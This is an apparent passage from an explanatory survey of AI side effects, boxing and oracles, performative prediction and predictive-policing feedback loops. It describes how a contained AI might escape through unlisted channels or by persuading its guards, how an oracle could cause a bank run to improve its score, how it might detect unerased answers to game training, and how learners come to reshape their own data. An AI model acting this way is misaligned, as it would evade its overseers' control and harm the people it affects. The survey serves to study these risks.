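Here ℓ is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, each harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance at one harmful action in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate will not exceed the target, provided a cautious enough agent is safe. In tests on programming tasks and text adventures, the actual rates came close to the targets.

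This largely solves the problem of choosing λ, at least where an occasional mistake is tolerable. It doesn't help with a harm that must never happen, because λ rises only after something has gone wrong. Harm that nobody observes counts as 0, which lowers λ.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for one another, some of which can damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of requests that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less. By contrast, feedback about which code had broken the absent team's tests seemed to let agents keep granting favours but choose safer ways to do them.

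Other researchers define side effects action by action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by whether anyone can reverse them, and explicitly covers disclosure. That is a sensible addition, because an agent can reveal a secret without losing any of its own options.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on insurance, includes the system boundary in its definition of a side effect. An action has a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the outlook for something the contract designates, such as a ledger or a production system, and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change by itself. If the contract lists a clinic's accounts but not its appointment book, an agent that deletes a patient's appointment has caused no side effect under this definition.

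## Containing an AI that only answers questions

Developers could try to cut off the paths by which an AI causes side effects, instead of penalising it for them. They would run it on an isolated computer and let it only answer questions. Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since the early 1970s, when they worried that a program might leak its users' data. Designers are likely to miss some of an isolated computer's connections to the outside, and they have to leave at least one open so that a person can read the answers.

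### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. Suppose a company uses an outside program to work out its tax. If the program gets the tax wrong, the company has the wrong figures as evidence, but if it passes the company's accounts to its owner, there will generally be no sign of it. Confining the program means running it so that it can't transmit information to anyone except the customer.

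Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is anything the computer keeps that the confined program can write and another program can read, such as a file. A legitimate channel is one the program uses as part of its job, such as the bill. The owner has to see the bill, and the amount on it could carry a little information about the customer. A bill that could be any of 1,000 amounts can carry about 10 bits, as much as ten yes-or-no answers. A covert channel is one that nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. The cache timing that seL4's proofs leave out is a covert channel in this sense.

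The simplest remedy is to forbid the program to call on any other program, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even the ordinary services of an operating system can leak. He proposed instead that the customer determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer can work out the bill from a published price list, and the owner can take the job or refuse it. For covert channels, the operating system has to make the program behave as the customer specified, perhaps by slowing it down. This may take substantial resources, so Lampson also suggested a less demanding option, limiting how much information a channel can carry and accepting some leakage. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

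These remedies work only on channels that somebody has found. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His six examples covered everything he could think of, and he treated the list as complete for the sake of argument. Anyone who claims to have confined a program is therefore making the environmental assumption that no other channels exist.

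### Circuits that used channels nobody had listed

Two experiments with evolved circuits show how that assumption can fail. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random designs, tests them, combines and slightly alters the better ones, and repeats. In both experiments, the researchers tested every design as a real circuit rather than in simulation, so a design could score well by any physical means.

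In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used artificial evolution to configure a 10 by 10 corner of a chip made of small cells, each of which performs a simple logical function and connects to its four neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but the circuit had none, so it had to distinguish periods of a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second using cells that react in a few billionths of a second. Many people thought this would be impossible.

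After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations of 50 designs each, the best circuit seemed to do the task perfectly. To find out how, Thompson first removed from the diagram every cell with no connected path to the output. He then had a program fix cells at a constant value, one after another, and undo any change that hurt performance. Fixing a cell with no path to the output should have had no effect, but fixing some of these cells made the circuit worse. Fixing one of them degraded the circuit severely, even though that cell's own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

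Engineers treat the cells of such a chip as logic gates that affect each other only through the wires between them. This is accurate enough for circuits that follow the usual design rules, but Thompson had deliberately dropped them. The evolved circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, but putting a 60-watt light bulb near the chip or opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening caused errors. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

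*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, using ten transistors and none of the capacitors that normally set the timing. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. Half of the 20 runs reached the target.

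Some circuits scored highly without oscillating properly. On an oscilloscope, their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high electrical resistance. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near, stayed high while the person remained there, and fell if the person was earthed, which confirmed the high resistance.

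Other circuits depended on the laboratory's equipment. Some earlier ones stopped working when the researchers unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe them, because the current was flowing through it. A simulated version worked once it included a resistor to represent the oscilloscope. Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged.

Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a new sense, like the radio, in simulation is practically impossible because the programmer must decide in advance which outside influences to include. An argument that a computer is isolated has the same weakness if it rests on a model of the computer, since the analyst can check only the channels in the model.

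The experiments are weaker evidence about what an AI would do in such a computer. Thompson's search made roughly 250,000 tests on real hardware, and any physical effect that raised the score could survive. Developers don't usually score a language model on the physical behaviour of the chips it runs on, so there is no similar pressure for it to discover radio. But the circuits show that a search can find an unlisted channel without aiming to escape, because using the channel improves the score. For an AI model, the more likely paths are in software, as they were when cyber evaluations reached real organisations in 2026.

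### Oracles and the people who read their answers

Suppose engineers closed every channel except the AI's answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions, and finds that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges".

In Lampson's terms, the answers are a legitimate channel. His remedy was to have the customer determine what the channel carries. That is reasonable for a bill, but people who ask a question usually can't determine what the answer should be, because they don't know it. Mathematical proofs are a partial exception, because a proof checker can verify them without a person reading them. Most questions have no such checker, so a person has to read the answer for it to be useful.

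*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is perfectly isolated and arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping would earn it the highest possible reward, and that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it. The last assumption is deliberately pessimistic about the people reading the answers, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people this way. It mentions informal games in which one person plays the oracle and tries to persuade another to let it out. The person playing the oracle won surprisingly often. This is weak evidence, since no dangerous AI was actually being contained, but it doesn't suggest that a determined guard is enough.

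One of their two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, resembles Lampson's cheaper option. The oracle has to choose from a list of answers that people are confident are safe, which might be only "yes" and "no". For a longer list, the designers could estimate the shortest message that might be dangerous and allow only shorter ones. If the list consists of companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, the reward can be

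$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company's shares at the end of the week. With ten companies, picking the best performer earns 1, the second best earns 8/9 and the worst earns 0.

The limit applies to a single answer, so several answers together can exceed it. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is fine if they can check the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before they run the second. If they can check only the complete answer, both oracles may earn more reward by each supplying half of a dangerous message, even though each half is on the safe list. For the same reason, an oracle that answers several questions must maximize only its reward for the current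 one.

Restricting an oracle to a short list of possible answers is a sensible protection if it could otherwise persuade people to release it. The restriction protects much less against an answer that causes harm because people believe it, since even a one-bit answer, such as yes or no, can do this.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure accuracy. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

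$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

For a fixed q, the expected score is lowest when p equals q, where it is q(1 − q). The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the true probability. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. They seem ideal for rewarding an honest oracle, but the argument assumes that the environment keeps q fixed, and publishing a forecast can change q.

Suppose that a bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody publishes an alarm. If a trusted oracle publishes one, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Both of these forecasts would be accurate once published:

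- A forecast of 5% causes no alarm, and its expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.
- A forecast of 99% causes the alarm, and its expected score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

The second score is almost five times better, so a system that chooses its forecasts to get the best score will publish the alarm and ruin the bank. It doesn't need to lie, want anything from the bank or leave its computer. A low-bandwidth oracle that could answer only "5%" or "99%" would do the same. A forecaster can get a better Brier score on a more predictable event, and a bank in the middle of a run is more predictable than a healthy one. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more generally that scoring oracles on accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable.

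*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that forecasts optimized for a proper scoring rule are usually inaccurate when they influence what they predict. In one of its examples, the chance of a bank run varies smoothly with the published forecast, and three forecasts would be accurate: 10%, 60% and 90%. Of these, 10% and 90% tie for the best expected Brier score, at 0.09 (lower is better). A forecast of 100% raises the true probability to 94.6%, so it is slightly wrong, but it has a better expected score of 0.054.

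Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, as in this example, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. The simulations used simple invented relationships between forecasts and outcomes, so these figures are only a first indication of what would happen with real relationships.

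For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes can choose a different scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the designer likes. But such a rule must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, and it still favours either the highest or the lowest of the accurate forecasts. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily good accuracy.

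Another option is to change how the system learns. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that adjust each forecast to fit the outcomes that followed the previous one, treating those outcomes as fixed. Under suitable conditions, the system reaches an accurate forecast without favouring the ones that are easiest to get right. The starting point determines which forecast it reaches. In the bank example above, a system that starts at 5% stays there, as does one that starts at 99%. The system would no longer have an incentive to ruin the bank, but it could still do so by accident.

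### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design rewards the oracle only for answers that nobody ever sees. When the oracle answers a question, a random device occasionally triggers what they call an erasure, which hides the answer from everyone. An automated system records the hidden answer, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read the answer.

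Let F be the quantity they asked about, o the oracle's answer and S a proper scoring rule in which higher is better, such as −(F − o)². Let E be the event of an erasure, and let I<sub>E</sub> be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o)$$

If the oracle gives the answer o, its expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] = P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E, o] + P(\text{not } E) \times 0$$

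The oracle can't change P(E), the probability of an erasure, because the random device determines it. It also can't use its answer to change F when E happens, because nobody reads the answer. It can therefore increase its expected reward only by making its answer o more accurate, and since the scoring rule S is proper, the best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. The oracle would get no reward for an answer that persuaded someone to release it, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

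F is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are now very different.

| Forecast | If people read it | If nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.9311 |

The middle column shows the scores for an ordinary oracle, and the right column shows the scores for a counterfactual oracle. When the forecast goes unread, the bank has only a 5% chance of failing, so a forecast that gives failure a 99% chance is nearly always badly wrong.

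The drawback is that the answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. In an experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the oracle learned to predict 6, but publishing this raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when the prediction was erased before anyone saw it and stayed well above zero otherwise. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but the design does not reward the oracle for finding it. The experiment illustrates the formula well but does not test safety, because the network could not have manipulated anyone.

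People who want a warning need a forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it. Suppose a bank has a 60% chance of failing if nobody is warned and a 1% chance if the government sees a warning and steps in. No published forecast can be accurate, because the government would step in if it read 60% but not if it read 1%. A counterfactual oracle answers 60%, so the government acts and the forecast looks wrong afterwards. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks generally want self-defeating predictions like this one. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely a human forecaster with great influence over the market is to make such predictions.

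### What the counterfactual oracle assumes

The formula is correct, but it holds only if nobody, including a curious engineer, reads an erased answer on the screen, in a log or in a backup. The automated scorer also reads the answer, so the scorer must be impossible to manipulate. Lampson's doubts about finding every channel apply here too.

How much an occasional leak matters depends on the rewards. In the bank example, people would have to see about 96% of the supposedly erased answers before the alarm scored better than the honest forecast. The margin is large because a wrong forecast loses so much reward and a perfect one gains so little. That margin wouldn't help if an escaped oracle could give itself an unlimited reward, because even a tiny chance of a leak might then be worth taking. Armstrong and O'Rourke cap the reward for escape in their model, and a real design would need a similar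 cap.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model, so nobody has to throw away real answers and there is no erased answer to leak. But the design then relies on the planning model correctly representing a world in which nobody reads the answer.

The original design also requires that people can find out the correct answer even when the oracle's answer is erased. If doctors ask whether a treatment works and the answer is erased, they have to try the treatment anyway, or the answer can't be scored. This is easy for share prices. It is much harder for a risky plan that nobody would attempt unless the oracle recommended it, and advice from a very capable AI might be most valuable for such plans.

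Other oracles can bring the incentive problem back. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on what people do after reading the second oracle's answer. An organisation can easily follow this rule itself, but the rule doesn't bind anyone else.

Suppose that two newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle on the same bank, and each independently erases 1% of its answers. When the first newspaper erases an answer, the second still publishes 99% of the time. If the second oracle forecasts an alarm, the chance that the bank fails in the first oracle's erased cases is

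$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.98$$

The first oracle's best answer is then 98%, which is also an alarm. The same calculation applies to the second oracle, so each oracle's alarm makes an alarm the other's best answer, although neither can influence its own score. If both start at 5%, they stay there, so the outcome depends on their starting answers. Each newspaper's safety argument would be sound if the other newspaper didn't exist. The newspapers could fix the problem by erasing their answers at the same time, but they would first have to know about each other.

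Later questions can create a similar problem. The formula covers one question at a time and assumes that the oracle optimizes only its reward for that question. An oracle that also optimized future rewards could gain from the effects of people reading today's answer, for example if the answer caused a bank run that made next month's questions easier.

The last assumption is that training produces an AI with the goal in the formula. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design in ordinary machine learning terms. The erased answers are the training examples. The system doesn't learn from the other episodes, which a reply quoted in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* calls "use" episodes. Training adjusts the AI until it scores well on the erased answers, but more than one goal could produce good scores.

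The AI might learn to forecast what will happen if nobody reads its answer, as intended, or it might learn to forecast what will actually happen. Its forecast of tomorrow's rainfall would be the same either way, so developers couldn't tell from a thousand rainfall questions which goal it had learned. Questions like the one about the bank would reveal the difference, because an AI with the second goal would sometimes forecast 99% in an erased case and score terribly. Developers would therefore need plenty of training questions whose outcomes depend on whether people read the answer.

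Even that would fail if the AI could tell in advance which answers would be erased. It could forecast 5% in those cases and 99% in the others, and its training score would look perfect. The network in the 26-company experiment could not do this, because its only input was the company's identity. A more capable AI would receive much more information with each question, and its developers would have to make sure that none of it revealed whether the answer would be erased.

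## Predictive policing and models that shape their own data

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, which learns only from forecasts that nobody acted on, most forecasting systems in real use learn from forecasts that people acted on. Those actions change what happens next, and the developers collect the result as new training data. In predictive policing, a program uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, a police department sends patrols there, and the patrols add to the records.

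### The assumption that the data stay the same

Developers usually test a predictive model by setting aside part of their data, training on the rest, and checking how well the model predicts the part it hasn't seen. The result is a guide to future performance only if future data come from the same source as the test data. Standard theory assumes that every example Z is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution D. Training then looks for the model settings θ with the lowest expected loss ℓ, a measure of error:

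$$\theta_{SL} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Since D doesn't depend on θ, the formula assumes that the data would be the same whichever model people used. Whatever they do with the predictions is outside the system boundary.

The assumption that new data will resemble the training data can fail because of an unmet condition, when the world changes by itself, as when a crash-prediction model trained in summer is first used in snow. It can also fail through feedback, when people's use of the model changes the data. Testing on data from before anyone used the model can't reveal this feedback.

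*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) recalls a model trained on hospital records that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk from pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was in the records, but only because doctors had treated the asthmatics more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the forecast and treated them less aggressively would remove the reason for their low risk.

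### A policing algorithm run on Oakland's records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied what a policing algorithm would do with police records from Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors. It comes from earthquake research and treats crimes a little like aftershocks. The predicted rate of crime in area r at time t is

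$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} k\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

where μ<sub>r</sub> is the area's background rate, t<sub>i</sub> are the times of past recorded crimes there, k is the average number of further crimes that each one triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. A burglary yesterday therefore raises today's forecast more than one last month. The formula doesn't include race or income, and its only information about crime is what the police recorded.

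To judge the forecasts, Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of drug crime that didn't come from the police. They combined a 2011 national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics, and estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city and across racial groups. But drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

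The algorithm mostly flagged places already over-represented in the records. In a simulation of 2011, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate.

No patrol ever followed these forecasts. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland's police had turned down predictive policing. The main result shows an algorithm reproducing an existing bias. It doesn't involve feedback, because the forecasts had no effect on the records.

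Lum and Isaac studied feedback in a second simulation. They increased the number of crimes observed by 20% wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The algorithm increasingly predicted that most crime would occur in the places it had already targeted. But the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation doesn't show how strong the feedback would be in a real city.

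Critics objected that PredPol neither forecasts drug crime nor trains on arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data also included reports that hadn't led to an arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) adds that journalists uncovered emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict.

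Another objection was that the estimate placed drug users at home, but people don't always use drugs there. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Where people live is only a rough proxy for where they use drugs, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

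### Patrols and records in an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds a ball of that colour. She records nothing about the area she didn't visit.

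Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first few days might go like this:

| Day | Balls for A and B | Chance of patrolling A | Area patrolled | Crime found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | A | Yes |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A | Yes |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 75% | B | No |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 75% | A | Yes |
| 5 | 4 and 1 | 80% | | |

By day 5, A has 80% of the recorded crime. The two areas could still be equally dangerous, because the officer has been to A three times and to B only once.

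If the crime rates are equal, A's share of the balls settles at a random level. If A and B start with one ball each, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. A longer history keeps the share closer to where it began. If earlier policing left 60 recorded crimes in A and 40 in B, A's final share will probably be between 50% and 70%, although the correct share is 50%. So when crime rates are equal, the loop leaves the old bias unchanged on average.

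Unequal rates lead to a more extreme result. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer will eventually spend all her time in B. With n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball is for B is

$$\frac{0.11\,n_B}{0.10\,n_A + 0.11\,n_B}$$

With ten balls each, this is 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. That would be the right share for B, but B's share keeps drifting upwards past it because, at every split, the chance that the next ball is for B is slightly higher than B's current share.

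However, "eventually" can mean a very long time. Leaving chance aside, if the urn starts with ten balls for each area, B would receive 90% of the patrols only after about 350 billion recorded crimes. When two areas are this similar, early luck matters far more than the runaway effect.

The feedback loop is faster when the difference in crime between areas is larger and the system discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with two Oakland areas whose estimated drug crime differed by about 30%, giving each record a 1% chance of being removed each day. The higher-crime area should have received 57% of the patrols, but within 1,000 days it was receiving nearly all of them.

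Their correction is to discard some of the crime records that patrols generate, with a larger share discarded in areas that get more patrols. Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate, but A gets 900 of the next 1,000 patrols and B gets 100. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. She then drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine for each. If B's rate were 11%, she would keep 9 and 9.9, which matches the ratio of the crime rates. She could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. Either way, the police change only the data they put into the forecasting software.

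The correction assumes that patrols in both areas are equally likely to notice and record a given crime. If officers search more people in A, A will still look more criminal after the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might not work if records don't track true crime rates.

Calls from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the patrol is. Suppose A has twice as much crime as B, residents report crime at its true rate, and reports and patrol discoveries count equally. The formula in Ensign and colleagues then gives A 73% of patrols in the long run, compared with a correct share of 67%. Without the reports, A would get 100%. Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasise that reports can't entirely remove the feedback, but in this example the remaining error is fairly small.

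### When the data depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. It replaces the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people use the model with settings θ. This brings the effect of the predictions inside the system boundary, and a model can now be good in two ways.

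A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that result from using that other model:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The data stay fixed in the search on the left but change with the model in the search on the right.

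A loan example, with numbers adapted from a biased coin in the paper, shows that the two can differ. A lender charges more interest when it forecasts a higher chance of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely. If the forecast is p, let the true chance be

$$q = 0.6 + 0.2p$$

A forecast of 75% is stable, because 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. Its expected squared error is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% is too high, because it results in a default rate of only 76.7%, but it has the lowest possible expected squared error, 0.1833. By overstating the risk, the lender pushes more borrowers into default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. The oracle that started a bank run improved its score in the same way.

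Repeated retraining moves the forecast toward the stable value of 75%. If the lender begins with a forecast of 70%, the default rate becomes 74%. A model retrained on that result forecasts 74%, and the next two forecast 74.8% and 74.96%. Each retraining reduces the distance to 75% to a fifth of what it was.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

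$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. In the loan example ε is 0.2 and both γ and β are 2, so the condition is 0.2 < 1.

If a model's predictions change the data too strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app forecasts a jam there, and crowd onto it whenever the app forecasts clear traffic. Each forecast is then wrong, and a model retrained on the latest result alternates between "jam" and "clear" forever. The app could do no better than forecast a 50% chance of a jam every time.

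The theorem itself assumes an environment in which the data depend only on the current model. In the urn, the data also depend on the whole history of patrols.

Stability also guarantees less than the word suggests. Suppose a model forecasts that all recorded crime will be in B, and every patrol goes to B. If only patrols record crime, the forecast comes true and retraining changes nothing. The loss doesn't include crimes in A that nobody records. In a related result, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts can pass demanding statistical checks against the outcomes they produce and still have the highest possible loss.

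### Systems that learn to make their task easier

The officer in the urn model gains nothing by distorting her records. Krueger and colleagues asked whether a learning system would learn to change its own data when this made its task easier.

In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the intended answer is to predict zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduces it by 1 in the next.

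Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this, because training adjusted them to reduce only the current round's error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A copy that happened to make its own future rounds easier scored well and got copied. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict more than 0.5, even though the measure of error had not changed.

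In a second test, an agent could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. Its designers wanted it to maximize only its reward in the current round. Population-based training again often led it to make the sacrifice anyway, and so did Q-learning, a standard method that doesn't copy winners. In three of five runs, the agent kept making the sacrifice 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to receive the reward for an earlier sacrifice while making another, and the learning method credited that reward to the new sacrifice.

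The researchers also built a toy news recommender. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically ended up as a single type of user. These shifts were larger than under ordinary training only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't exploit such shifts.

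A possible remedy is to keep moving each program between separate copies of the environment, so that any change it makes benefits another program. This brought the behaviour close to normal levels in the two simple tests but didn't work in the recommender.

All three environments are artificial, and Krueger and colleagues deliberately built an opportunity to exploit feedback into each. The experiments don't measure how often this happens in real recommenders, or in chatbots, which can also influence the users whose ratings train them. But they show that a change in the training method alone can determine whether a system exploits feedback, so a safety argument based on what the system is trained to predict is incomplete.

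### How strong the loop is in real policing

Direct evidence from deployed policing systems is scarce. The Markup (2021) attributed the shortage of independent studies to vendors not releasing their raw data. Much of the more recent evidence still comes from simulations.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. The study compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, an older approach that sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes. Each day's detections and reports were added to the data for the next forecast.

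Both approaches concentrated patrols over time. PredPol's method was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings and usually had the smallest racial gap, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. With some of the data, patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

The comparison with hot spots policing is useful because a department that gives up the software will probably still use its records to plan patrols. But the simulation treated the city's crime records as the true pattern of crime, so it couldn't reveal any bias already in them. It also assumed that patrols detect crime without preventing any.

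If these patrols prevent crime, as intended, the feedback can run the other way. Recorded crime falls where the police go, and they are sent elsewhere based on the next forecast. This wouldn't trap patrols in one place, but it still violates the fixed-data assumption, since the model may rate a street as safe only because police have been protecting it, much as with the asthmatic patients.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reviews field trials, which had mixed results. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. About 20,000 patrols there made only four arrests, too few to add much to the arrest data, although officers may have recorded other incidents.

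A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when PredPol's algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. This gives some reassurance about replacing the analysts with the algorithm. But as Semsar and colleagues point out, the trial didn't examine whether patrols became more concentrated after the algorithm had been used for a long time.

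Vendors have also argued that their data come mainly from victims. That would remove most of the loop in the urn model, but it wouldn't make the data accurate. Suppose 100 crimes occur in one district and victims report 20% of them, while 60 occur in another and victims report 50%. The police see 20 crimes in the first district and 30 in the second, so they send more patrols to the second, even though it has less crime. Akpinar and colleagues found this kind of error in a simulation based on surveys of crime victims in Bogotá. Unlike runaway feedback, it needn't grow over time. It also isn't obvious which groups it harms, since in one American study that they cite, victims were most likely to report an assault when both victim and attacker were Black.

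Victims' reports also depend partly on policing. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. Bad policing can make people report less. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls. A model trained on calls would have treated this decrease as a fall in crime.

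According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol software in spring 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead proposes checking crime records by comparing areas with similar crime patterns to find records that look inconsistent, but warns that a discrepancy doesn't show how much crime is missing.

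## The ChatGPT sycophancy update of April 2025

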